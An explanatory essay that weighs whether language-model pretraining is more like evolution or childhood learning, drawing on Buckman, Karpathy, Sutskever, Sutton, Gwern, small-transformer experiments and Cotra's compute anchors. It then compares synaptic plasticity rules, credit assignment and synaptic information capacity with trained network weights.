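In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman lists ways that training a network differs from teaching a person. A network finishes training before it is used, while people learn as they go. It also needs several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Teaching it a new skill by fine-tuning takes a large dataset, where a person may need only an explanation. Fine-tuning can also wreck skills the model already had. Buckman thinks these differences look so large because researchers chose the wrong comparison, and he instead compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning.

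Evolution and pretraining both take a lot of time and resources. Evolution took billions of years to compress the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, and pretraining compresses a large share of human writing into weights. On this reading, the slowness of pretraining is not a shortcoming, because we wouldn't expect evolution to produce a skill from three examples either.

Evolution and pretraining are also both over before a person is born or a model is put to use. A person's genome is settled at conception, much as a model's weights are settled at release. The processes are over only for the individual, since species keep evolving and developers keep adjusting weights after pretraining.

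Finally, evolution and pretraining both produce something that learns quickly. Patel points out that models seem most intelligent when they backtrack from a mistake halfway through an answer. That happens in the context window, and the ability emerged from pretraining, much as the human ability to learn emerged from evolution.

Buckman also draws a mathematical link between natural selection and gradient descent. Under certain assumptions, natural selection moves the average of a trait in the direction that increases fitness. Geneticists calculate the change per generation by multiplying the trait's heritable variance by the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. Suppose the birds on an island differ in beak depth, with a heritable variance of 0.5 square millimeters, and each extra millimeter raises log fitness by 0.2. The average beak then deepens by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 millimeters in a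 generation. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a step size, though Buckman says backpropagation finds the slope vastly more efficiently than natural selection does.

Karpathy makes a more modest claim when he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away*, he gives the example of a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth, a skill that evolution must have built in. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which also builds in a great deal that reinforcement learning can then improve on. Karpathy is wary of pushing the comparison further, and says that engineers are building "ghosts" and not animals because the models learn by imitating people's writing.

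### Patel's objection and Karpathy's reply

Patel objects that a genome is too small to encode every synapse in the brain, so evolution must have produced a procedure for acquiring knowledge during life. Pretraining instead puts the knowledge directly into the weights.

Buckman concedes much of this. Language models already have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn. One reader of the essay replied that the count of weights is misleading, because the "real" model inside them is probably much smaller. At 16 bits each, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 hold about 1.1 trillion bits, roughly 190 times the genome's maximum. A smaller model inside them might still fit within that maximum, since Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a digit-recognizing network by more than 190 times and lost only a few points of accuracy. But digit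 recognition has a regular structure, so a short rule can generate that skill more easily than it can generate arbitrary facts such as dates of birth.

Karpathy accepts that evolution involves some "miraculous compression", and answers that pretraining does two separate things. It stores knowledge, and it builds circuits that carry out general procedures, including in-context learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an early example in Patel's 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a GPT-2-era model could continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression, although it had never seen that list. Karpathy thinks the stored knowledge may even hold models back, because they rely on it when they should be reasoning. He would like to remove most of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

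Under this reply, the comparison to evolution holds for the learning circuits but not for the facts. Patel's side of the contrast is also too strong, because evolution does pass on some specific abilities. The zebra is one example, and deer mice that dig their biological parents' style of burrow are another. Evolution and pretraining both transmit abilities along with ways of learning, but pretraining transmits far more detail.

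### A change of mind on LessWrong

The same argument about information persuaded one defender of the evolution reading to retreat. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, responded to a friend's remark that children learn language from far less data than ChatGPT. It argued that the training process should be compared with evolution, and that ChatGPT's own learning should be judged by how it uses what a person told it earlier in the conversation. On this view, ChatGPT knows that Lincoln was a president roughly as a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot stove.

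A commenter disagreed, based on estimates of how much information each system stores. A synapse and a weight hold a similar amount of information, to within a factor of ten or so. Since the genome is far too small to specify the synapses, something like 99.9% of what people "know", measured in synaptic strengths, must come from their own lives. The commenter also noted that a model's weights hold far more information than its context window, just as a brain's synapses hold far more than short-term memory. That makes the context window a poor match for a lifetime of experience.

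The author was "eventually convinced" on most points and added a note withdrawing most of the post. The accompanying list of mistakes includes more than the synapse count. The author had inherited the belief that a child's surroundings contain too little data and had never checked it. The post had also mentioned, as an afterthought, that children get a great deal of information from sources other than language, and the author now saw this as a strong objection to the rest of the post.

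Even after the exchange, the author still suspected that the brain stores things redundantly, much as a short program can become a very long file when translated into machine instructions. If so, the 99.9% figure measures storage and is weak evidence of how much of human ability comes from experience. The work on genomic networks supports that doubt, since a few hundred numbers could generate hundreds of thousands of useful weights. Still, the author ended up recommending analogies mainly as a way to find differences.

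### The childhood reading and its missing words

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, by Steven Byrnes, instead compares the genome with the code that engineers write to build and train a system, learning within a lifetime with the training itself, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained system. Engineers take over the role of evolution. Byrnes's example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man, but the comparison also fits a language model, in which a small specification produces a large learned object, as a genome does. The code that defines a network and its training takes up kilobytes, while the weights of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 take up about 140 gigabytes.

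Pretraining involves far more language than a childhood, which weakens the comparison. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours every day would hear 144,000 words a day, and fewer than a billion by the age of 18. Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than ten thousand times as many. No child hears speech that constantly, so the true ratio is larger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the pretraining data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply somehow".

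One reply is that children also see, hear and touch. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fiber carries ten bits a second, the two eyes deliver 20 million bits a second, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁵ bits over 18 years of waking life. Llama 3's training text contains at most 17 bits per token, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, an 18-year-old has received about 30 times as much data as the model.

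The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, rejects this way of counting because most of the signal is repetition. A person looking at a computer screen receives millions of bits every second and learns almost nothing from most of them. Estimates of the content of an image, video or sound are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At 1,000 tokens per scene, and on the generous assumption that a child sees a completely new scene every waking second, the total by age 18 is about 380 billion tokens, a fortieth of what Llama 3 was trained on. Internet text is repetitive too, so the corrected comparison could be off in either direction, but the child no longer has a large advantage.

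Gwern also argues that if intelligence depended on the volume of sensory input, blindness should be devastating, because the eyes supply most of that volume. Gwern writes that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but often have normal general reasoning. The claim about reasoning is the important one for the argument, but the claim about language is too sweeping. Blind children may start to talk a little late, but they generally become as fluent as sighted people. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth acquire sign language at about the same age as hearing children acquire speech. Lasting difficulty is common among deaf children who have no full language, signed or spoken, in their early years.

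Losing a sense does much less harm than losing language, which is hard to explain if the amount of sensory input accounts for the gap between children and models. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch and earned a college degree. Experience could still matter, since blind and deaf children move around, handle objects and find out what happens. A second common reply is that this active exploration makes each experience more informative. Gwern is skeptical of that too, because children often explore almost at random and will watch the same video hundreds of times.

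### Are the models really slow learners?

Gwern thinks neural networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do on comparable tasks. Models can learn from a few examples in context, and can pick up some of an unfamiliar language from a book about it. Researchers have trained networks on about as much text as a child encounters, and have compared networks with chicks raised in virtual reality. In ordinary training, a model such as GPT-3 can memorize whole pages after seeing them once, which few people can do.

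These comparisons make it more puzzling that pretraining needs so much data. Gwern speculates that people need less because their brains are larger. By a loose estimate, the brain has 100 trillion adjustable connections, while GPT-3 had about 0.1 trillion weights, and larger networks generally learn more from each piece of data. Human brains may be so large relative to the data they receive that they learn general rules and remember few details. To test this, which no one has yet done, Gwern proposes training models with trillions of weights on small, varied datasets to see whether they become more like people.

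Evolution is the more common explanation for why people need little data, since their ancestors may have already collected it. Sutskever finds this convincing for vision and movement. He recalls that at five, after seeing little of the world beyond his parents' house, he could recognize cars well enough to drive. A teenager needs only about ten hours of practice to learn to drive. But he doubts that evolution explains mathematics and programming, since no distant ancestor did either. If people reliably learn those from few examples, he argues, the reason is probably a better learning method than models have, rather than inherited knowledge. He accepts that models outperform the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and his claim is about how much training they need to get there. The argument would be weaker if mathematics mostly reuses older abilities, such as judging quantity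 and space, that evolution had time to shape.

Sutskever says pretraining "tries to play the role of both" evolution and childhood and has no exact human counterpart. Amodei also places it in between. He accepts that models need trillions of tokens while no person sees trillions of words, and he attributes part of the difference to models starting blank. He arranges human adaptation on a scale from evolution through long-term learning and short-term learning to immediate reaction. Pretraining falls between evolution and long-term learning, and in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term learning. This description is sensible, but it predicts little, because almost any finding about data is compatible with a process that may sit anywhere between two points.

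### Sutton's rejection of both readings

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that animals have anything like a pretraining phase. In Patel's 2025 interview *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he describes learning as trying things and seeing what happens. An infant waves its arms and moves its eyes, and nobody supplies the correct movement for it to copy. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, which he thinks does not teach it what will happen next in the world. He also denies that pretraining provides useful initial beliefs for later learning, because an initial belief has to be a guess the learner can check, and he sees no goal or outcome in text prediction to check it against. Sutton says that "all learning is continual" in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

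Patel's best counterexample, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is seal hunting in the Arctic. No one could work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal. People developed the method over generations, and each generation had to begin by copying its elders. Sutton agrees with this account but sees such copying as a thin layer on top of trial and error. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a person.

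Young songbirds memorize an adult's song, so copying is not unique to people. But Sutton is partly right, because the bird hears the target sound without receiving the muscle movements that produce it, and has to find them by practice. A child learning to talk faces the same problem. A language model in pretraining is always given the exact token it should have produced, and no animal gets correction that complete. Pretraining differs from childhood in this way, but that doesn't make imitation a bad starting point. Patel pointed out that models trained by reinforcement after pretraining had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics involves calculating consequences, whereas an agent in the physical world has to discover them.

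### Testing the evolutionary prediction in small transformers

Comparing pretraining to evolution leads to a testable prediction, because natural selection tends to fix traits in stable conditions and keep them flexible in changeable ones. In a classic experiment, Conrad Waddington heated fruit fly pupae, and some grew wings that lacked certain veins. He bred only from those flies, and after some generations their descendants grew such wings without any heat, so a response to the environment had become a fixed trait.

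Ku and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small four-layer transformers. In their experiments, training steps represented generations, and a prompt represented the cues an individual encounters in its lifetime. They varied how stable the task was over training and how reliable the prompt was.

In the first task, the network saw ten points from a wave and predicted the wave's value at another point. After each training step, the researchers mixed the wave's height and position with new random values, keeping a fraction α of the old ones. The wave never changed when α was 1, and it was replaced at every step when α was 0. They made the prompt less reliable by adding random noise to the ten points.

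The second task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labeled characters, one of which the network had to label. The network could copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from its weights. The researchers controlled how often the hidden labels flipped during training and how often the label in the prompt was wrong.

To test which source a trained network relied on, the researchers gave it prompts that contradicted its recent training. An answer that matched the prompt indicated in-context learning, and one that matched the training indicated in-weights learning. The preference score is the network's error against the weights' answer divided by the sum of its errors against both answers. For example, errors of 0.9 against the weights' answer and 0.1 against the prompt's answer give a score of 0.9, which indicates strong reliance on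 the prompt.

In the main results, as in biology, stable tasks favored storing information in the weights, and changeable tasks favored using the prompt. In a parallel to Waddington's flies, the network trained on the character task with stable labels relied on the prompt early in training and later stored the labels in its weights.

Contrary to the theory, the network kept using the prompt when it was always right, even though the labels never changed. An animal needs resources to maintain flexibility, so selection should remove it once it is useless. A transformer may need almost none to keep the ability, or memorizing 1,623 labels may be too hard when copying from the prompt works. The order in which the strategies appeared supports the idea that the difficulty of learning them matters. In the wave task, where memorizing one curve is easy and working out a new curve from ten points is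 hard, networks used their weights first and context later. Cutting the alphabet from 1,623 characters to 100 made memorizing easier, and networks then used their weights first in the character task too.

Ku and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are far simpler than language, but the experiments help address Patel's objection because they indicate when pretraining should produce facts and when it should produce learning ability. The capital of France is the same in millions of documents, so the weights can store it, but the name of a character in a new story has to come from the context. The experiments don't settle whether pretraining is more like evolution or a childhood. A person also memorizes what stays the same and looks up what changes, so a lifetime of learning could produce the same division.

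### Evolving the starting weights

A more literal model of evolution places each network's learning inside an evolutionary process. Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez built one in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2026), a preprint that eLife posted in August with its reviews. They briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent, then scored its performance. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights the parents had before training, with small random changes. Nothing a parent learned passed directly to its offspring, unlike in the Lamarckian scheme of Shuvaev and colleagues.

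The evolved networks could not do the tasks before training. After 2,000 generations, one kept a pole balanced on a moving cart for about 5 time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than an untrained network. In another task, networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. After 4,000 generations, their error had not fallen. But when the researchers trained them by gradient descent, they mastered the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without the evolved start.

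This looks like a pure case of what Patel credits to evolution, a better ability to learn without the knowledge itself, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Selection and the final test used the same set of facts, so the evolved weights may have given the network a hidden head start on that task. One reviewer suspected that evolution had only pushed the network's internal responses to different items far apart, which would make the items easy to label. Another asked for a comparison without selection, in which a network repeatedly trains briefly and then receives random changes, to measure how much selection contributes. The reviewers pointed to close predecessors going back to a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, and eLife rated the evidence "incomplete". The offspring also inherited every weight individually, which would be impossible through a genome.

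### Two forecasts thirteen orders of magnitude apart

Choosing whether to compare training to evolution or to a childhood once had a large effect on a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough, and had to decide which computation to count. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, one option, the lifetime anchor, counts what one brain computes from birth to age 32, and another, the evolution anchor, counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons.

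A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a lifetime of 32 years, or about a billion seconds, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median estimate for the lifetime anchor was higher, about 10²⁸, because human engineering is usually less efficient than nature. The estimate for evolution was about 10⁴¹, or ten trillion times more. If developers quadrupled their computing power every year, they would need more than 21 years to get from the lower estimate to the higher one. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and put most of the weight on intermediate estimates based on how neural networks improve with size.

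Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version used around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several times the bare figure for a human lifetime. Developers rarely publish how much compute their leading models used, but outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶, and the largest runs of 2026 have probably passed 10²⁷. These runs are within about a factor of ten of Cotra's lifetime estimate and about 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate.

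The lowest estimate from the lifetime comparison was too optimistic, since developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP years ago without causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The evolution figure looks far too high as a requirement for useful work. Amodei told Patel that models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, and no developer had come near 10⁴¹ FLOP by then. Pretraining has two advantages that evolution lacked. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight, and the training text was written by people whose brains had already been shaped by evolution and childhood.

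## Does a synapse do the job of a trained weight?

Synapses and trained weights both set how strongly one unit affects another, but the comparison is weaker for how each gets its value and how long it keeps it. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight in an artificial network from the error at the output. Synapses also change with experience, but most of the rules neuroscientists have found for them involve no such calculation.

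Even the claim that synapses store memories is a hypothesis, which *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* traces to the psychologist Donald Hebb. Much of the evidence is correlational. For example, synapses in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, grow stronger when mice learn to fear a sound. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* cites an experiment that went beyond correlation. Researchers used light to shrink recently strengthened connections, and the animals lost a motor skill they had just learned.

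### Correlation and error

Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest formula for this is

Δw = η × x × y

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is the learning rate, or step size. The step that gradient descent took with the two-weight unit, written the same way, is

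Δw = η × x × (t − y)

where t is the target, the output the unit should have produced.

Suppose the input is 1, the output is 0.8, the target is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The Hebbian rule raises the weight by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08 because both ends of the connection were active. The gradient rule lowers it by 0.1 × 1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03 because the output was too high.

The gap between the two rules widens with repetition. If this is the unit's only input, its weight started at 0.8. After ten rounds, the gradient rule has lowered the weight to about 0.60, close to the target, while the Hebbian rule has raised it to about 2.07. The Hebbian weight keeps growing because a stronger connection produces a larger output, which produces a larger increase. A Hebbian rule can learn which things occur together, but it needs something else to keep it stable.

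A Hebbian rule can also reproduce the gradient step if it runs twice. Suppose an outside signal first holds the output at the target of 0.5, and the rule strengthens the connection by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The network then runs freely, and the reversed rule weakens the connection by 0.08. The net change is −0.03, the same as the gradient step. The two formulas are therefore more similar than they look, provided the brain has a way to supply the target.

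In real neurons, the order of the spikes matters. In the late 1990s, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo stimulated pairs of cultured neurons from the hippocampus. A synapse strengthened if its spike arrived shortly before the receiving neuron fired, and weakened if it arrived shortly after. This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and the usual formula has two halves:

- Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ) when the input comes first
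- Δw = −A₋ × e^(−Δt/τ) when the input comes second

Δt is the gap between the spikes, and τ, often about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. With A₊ at 0.01 and A₋ at 0.012, an input that arrives 10 milliseconds early strengthens the synapse by about 0.006, and one that arrives 10 milliseconds late weakens it by about 0.007. At a gap of 200 milliseconds, the effect is more than ten thousand times smaller than its maximum. This is a serious limit, because the consequences of an action usually take longer than that to appear. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* points out that natural behavior unfolds over seconds to minutes.

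### Signals that arrive seconds later

Three-factor rules bridge the delay. Activity at a synapse leaves a temporary chemical mark, called an eligibility trace, and a later signal such as dopamine turns what remains of the trace into a change in strength:

Δw = η × M × (x × y) × e^(−T/τ)

M is the strength of the signal, T is how late it arrives, and τ is now measured in seconds. If the activities are the same as before, the trace fades with a τ of two seconds, and a reward signal of 1 arrives two seconds late, the synapse strengthens by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.03. If dopamine dips because an expected reward did not appear, M is negative and the synapse weakens. If dopamine does not change, the synapse stays the same.

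The hippocampus has a faster rule for changing synapses. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported that a single plateau potential could turn a silent neuron in a mouse's hippocampus into a place cell. A plateau potential is an unusually long electrical surge in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. Inputs active within a few seconds of the surge grow stronger, whether or not they helped the neuron to fire. Neuroscientists call this behavioral timescale plasticity.

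Because the rule works over seconds, what a neuron learns depends on how fast the animal is moving. If inputs from the previous two seconds count, a neuron in a mouse running at 20 centimeters a second will start firing about 40 centimeters before the place where the surge occurred. At twice the speed, the distance doubles. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* found that new place fields, the stretches of track where a cell fires, were wider when the mouse ran faster. The fields also appeared abruptly. On average, a neuron acquired its field after about 23 laps, and had been active at that spot on only about one of those laps.

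Further experiments support a causal role for the surge. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single hippocampal neurons whenever a mouse reached a chosen place in a virtual environment, and those neurons developed a stable response to that place. In the living brain, according to *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighboring area, triggers the surge. A surge does not change synapses that have received no recent input.

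The same rule can weaken synapses. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, modeled it with separate traces for strengthening and weakening. A simple version is

Δw = P × (w_max − w) − D × w

where w_max is the greatest possible strength, and P and D depend on how close in time the input was to the surge. With w_max at 1, P at 0.5 and D at 0.1, a weak synapse of 0.1 gains 0.44 in one step, and a strong one of 0.9 loses 0.04. A neuron that already responds to one place can therefore switch to another within a few laps, the kind of change that *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* set out to explain.

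Behavioral timescale plasticity makes one large change, whereas gradient descent makes many thousands of small ones. The surge acts as a teaching signal from outside the synapse, which the plain Hebbian rule lacks. But as far as anyone knows, the surge marks the moment as important and does not measure how far the neuron's response was from a target.

A single neuron can follow more than one learning rule at once. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked synapses on two sets of dendrites in the same cortical neurons while mice learned a task (*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*). Synapses near the cell body strengthened when they were active together with the neuron's own spikes, roughly as Hebb proposed. Synapses on the distant upper branches strengthened when their neighbors were active, even when the team blocked the neuron's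 spikes. Engineers, by contrast, usually train every weight in a network by the same rule.

### From milliseconds to years

Unlike a trained weight, a strengthened synapse can weaken by itself, and how fast it weakens depends on how it was strengthened. In slices of hippocampus, a single brief burst of stimulation strengthens synapses for about three hours, according to *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture*. Three bursts spaced ten minutes apart strengthen them for at least eight hours, about as long as a slice experiment runs, and similar changes in living animals can last for months. The extra bursts make the strengthening last longer without making it larger. So a synapse has both a strength and a degree of permanence, whereas an ordinary weight has only a strength.

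The lasting form of this strengthening, which neuroscientists call long-term potentiation, requires new proteins. A neuron makes many of them in its cell body, which may be hundreds of micrometers from the synapse that needs them, and they could end up at thousands of other synapses instead. The leading explanation of how the proteins reach the right synapses is synaptic tagging and capture, which *Synapses tagged, memories kept* reviews. Strong activity starts protein production, and the activated synapses set a temporary molecular tag that captures the proteins as they pass.

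Uwe Frey and Richard Morris tested this idea in 1997. They strongly stimulated one set of inputs, then weakly stimulated another set on the same neurons. The weak stimulation would normally produce a short-lived change, but this change lasted, apparently because its tags captured proteins whose production the strong stimulation had triggered. The proteins can be produced before or after the tag is set, according to *The how and why for multiple forms of hippocampal LTP*. An ordinary event might therefore become memorable because something important happened within an hour or two of it. This is the best-understood form of synaptic consolidation, and it has inspired elastic weight consolidation, a method that makes some weights in an artificial network harder to change than others.

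Neurons also adjust all their synapses together, a process called homeostatic scaling. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured neurons from rat cortex for two days and found that the synapses grew stronger by a common factor. When they made the neurons overactive, the synapses weakened. Halving strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.2 makes the neuron less active but keeps the ratio between its inputs, which preserves much of what it has learned. Scaling helps to contain Hebbian runaway, but it works over hours or days, and runaway can develop within minutes, so theorists suspect that faster mechanisms also limit it.

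Connections also appear and disappear. Most synapses that excite a neuron sit on spines, tiny knobs on its dendrites that researchers can photograph repeatedly in living mice.

| Process | What happens | Time involved |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | The order of two spikes strengthens or weakens a synapse | Spikes within tens of milliseconds |
| Short-term plasticity | Recent spikes make a synapse temporarily stronger or weaker, a possible store for working memory | Tens of milliseconds to minutes |
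| Eligibility trace | A synapse stays open to a later signal such as dopamine or a plateau potential | Seconds |
| Early potentiation | A synapse strengthens without new proteins | Minutes to hours |
| Synaptic tag | A synapse can capture newly made proteins | An hour or two |
| Late potentiation | New proteins stabilize the change | Hours to months |
| Homeostatic scaling | All of a neuron's synapses change by a common factor | Hours to days |
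| Spine turnover in the hippocampus | Connections grow and vanish | One to two weeks on average |
| Stable spines in the neocortex | Connections persist | Months to years |

### How could a brain assign credit?

In a network with several layers, you can't tell from the output error alone which earlier connections caused it. Neuroscientists and engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose an output is too high by 0.3, and a neuron feeds into it through a connection of −2. More activity in that neuron would lower the output. Backpropagation multiplies the output's error of −0.3 by −2 and gives the neuron an error of +0.6, so its active inputs strengthen. If the connection had been +2, they would have weakened. But a synapse on the earlier neuron has no direct access to the strength of that later connection.

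Dopamine does not solve this, because it reaches large groups of neurons at once. Neurons that helped and neurons that hindered get the same signal, and only many repetitions can separate them. Backpropagation avoids the problem by sending errors backward through the same weights that carried activity forward. The brain would need a matching set of return connections to do this. *Local processors*, a 2026 review of computation in dendrites, lists this requirement among the reasons to consider backpropagation biologically implausible. The objection weakened in 2016, when Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn when errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward weights gradually adapt to them.

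One proposal is that some cortical neurons specialize in carrying errors. In the model that Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) present in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex signal errors and neurons in a deeper layer represent the outside world. The two groups send signals between brain areas in opposite directions, and each deep neuron receives its own error from its neighbors. The network learns continuously, without alternating between computing an answer and correcting it. It learned a range of tasks about as well as networks trained by ordinary backpropagation.

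Researchers have recorded responses to mismatches between expected and actual events in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, often in these upper layers. Max and colleagues argue that a cortex that has error signals would probably make full use of them. This is a reasonable guess, but neurons can respond to surprise for other reasons, such as to direct attention.

The other proposal reverses the order in backpropagation, where the weights change first and the network's activity differs the next time it runs. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, suggest that the neurons first settle into a pattern that would have produced the right answer, and the synapses then change to make that pattern easier to reach. They call this prospective configuration.

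Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose an input of 1 reaches a single hidden unit through a weight of 1, and that unit drives both expectations through weights of 1. Backpropagation with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from it to the sound unit, both to 0.9. The expected sound falls from 1 to 0.81, but the expected smell also falls, from 1 to 0.9, although it was correct.

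Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at two-thirds, a compromise between its input and the two outcomes. At that level the expected smell would be too weak, so the rule strengthens the smell connection and weakens the others. On the next visit, the expected sound is 0.92 and the expected smell is 0.99. The expected sound falls less than under backpropagation, but for each unit it falls, the expected smell falls by less than a third as much as it does under backpropagation.

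In simulations by Song and colleagues, this advantage grew with the depth of the network, and it was useful when weights had to change after every example, as they presumably do in animals. Engineers usually average over a batch of examples, which reduces the problem. The simulated networks were tiny compared with a language model, and each example takes extra time because the activity has to settle.

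The best recent evidence comes from a study by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues, published in *Nature* in February 2026 and described in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. The team connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a display and a supply of sugary rewards. Mice earned rewards by making some of these neurons more active and the others less active, which they learned to do within a week. As the mice learned, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites. When the researchers inhibited those signals, the mice failed to learn.

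This is strong evidence against the view that the cortex learns only from broadcast signals such as dopamine, but it does not show that the brain uses backpropagation. The experimenters had connected the neurons directly to the reward, so the study did not test whether errors can pass back through several stages, which is the hard part of credit assignment. Both proposals also need signals tailored to individual neurons.

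The location of the signals is more informative. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes a network in which dendrites calculate errors themselves, as the difference between excitation from higher areas and inhibition from nearby cells. This fits the finding in mice well. Max and colleagues simulated other models of this kind and found that they stopped working beyond two brain areas. However, one arrangement of their own circuit also delivers errors to the upper dendrites.

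The two proposals overlap. In the circuit with error neurons, each deep neuron combines ordinary input with an error signal. When the error signal is very weak, the neuron's activity hardly changes before its synapses do, and the result approaches backpropagation. When the signal is strong, activity shifts first, as Song and colleagues propose. Experimenters could try to distinguish the proposals by measuring how far a neuron's activity moves toward its later, learned level before its synapses change.

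### Bits in a synapse

Weights and synapses can also be compared by how much information they store. A developer may store each weight in 16 bits, and can often compress it to about 4 bits with little loss in the model's performance. The usual figure for a synapse is 4.7 bits, from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*.

Researchers reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometers from electron microscope images. In a few places, one incoming fiber had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same spikes, so a precise learning rule should have made them equally large. The spread within each pair was only about 8% of the average size, while the largest spine head in the block had 60 times the volume of the smallest. At the researchers' threshold, two sizes were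 distinguishable if they differed by about 18%. It takes 25 steps of 18% to cover a 60-fold range, which gives 26 distinguishable sizes, or about 4.7 bits per synapse.

The estimate rests on 17 pairs of synapses from three animals, and on size as a stand-in for strength. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the main block with a different method and found 24 sizes, with a margin of error of about 5, or between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but it is not independent evidence because both analyses used the same block. The capacity may also change with experience. The preprint *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that strengthening synapses increased it in another part of the hippocampus. *The Cognitive Kardashev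 Scale* (2026) misreads the 4.7-bit estimate as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only about 2.2 bits.

A synapse works differently from a trained weight, even if the two store similar numbers of bits. A weight multiplies its input by the same amount every time, while a synapse often fails to transmit a spike. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that transmits one spike in five would have to average over about 580 spikes to reach the precision they observed. At one spike a second, that would take almost ten minutes.

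A synapse can also store information through which neurons it connects. If a neuron can connect to any of 1,000 possible partners, the partner it connects to can record about 10 bits, twice as much as the strength of the connection. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* calculates storage in this way. An ordinary artificial network cannot store information this way because its wiring is fixed.

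### Why synapse counts and parameter counts do not match up

The human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the largest artificial networks have about 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, according to *Hostages* (2026). The brain therefore has 100 to 10,000 times as many synapses as these networks have parameters. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) uses this gap to argue that human-level intelligence might require 10¹⁵ parameters, or even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹ because neurons are more complex than artificial units. The paper offers this as a reason to consider very large models but doesn't claim that they are necessary.

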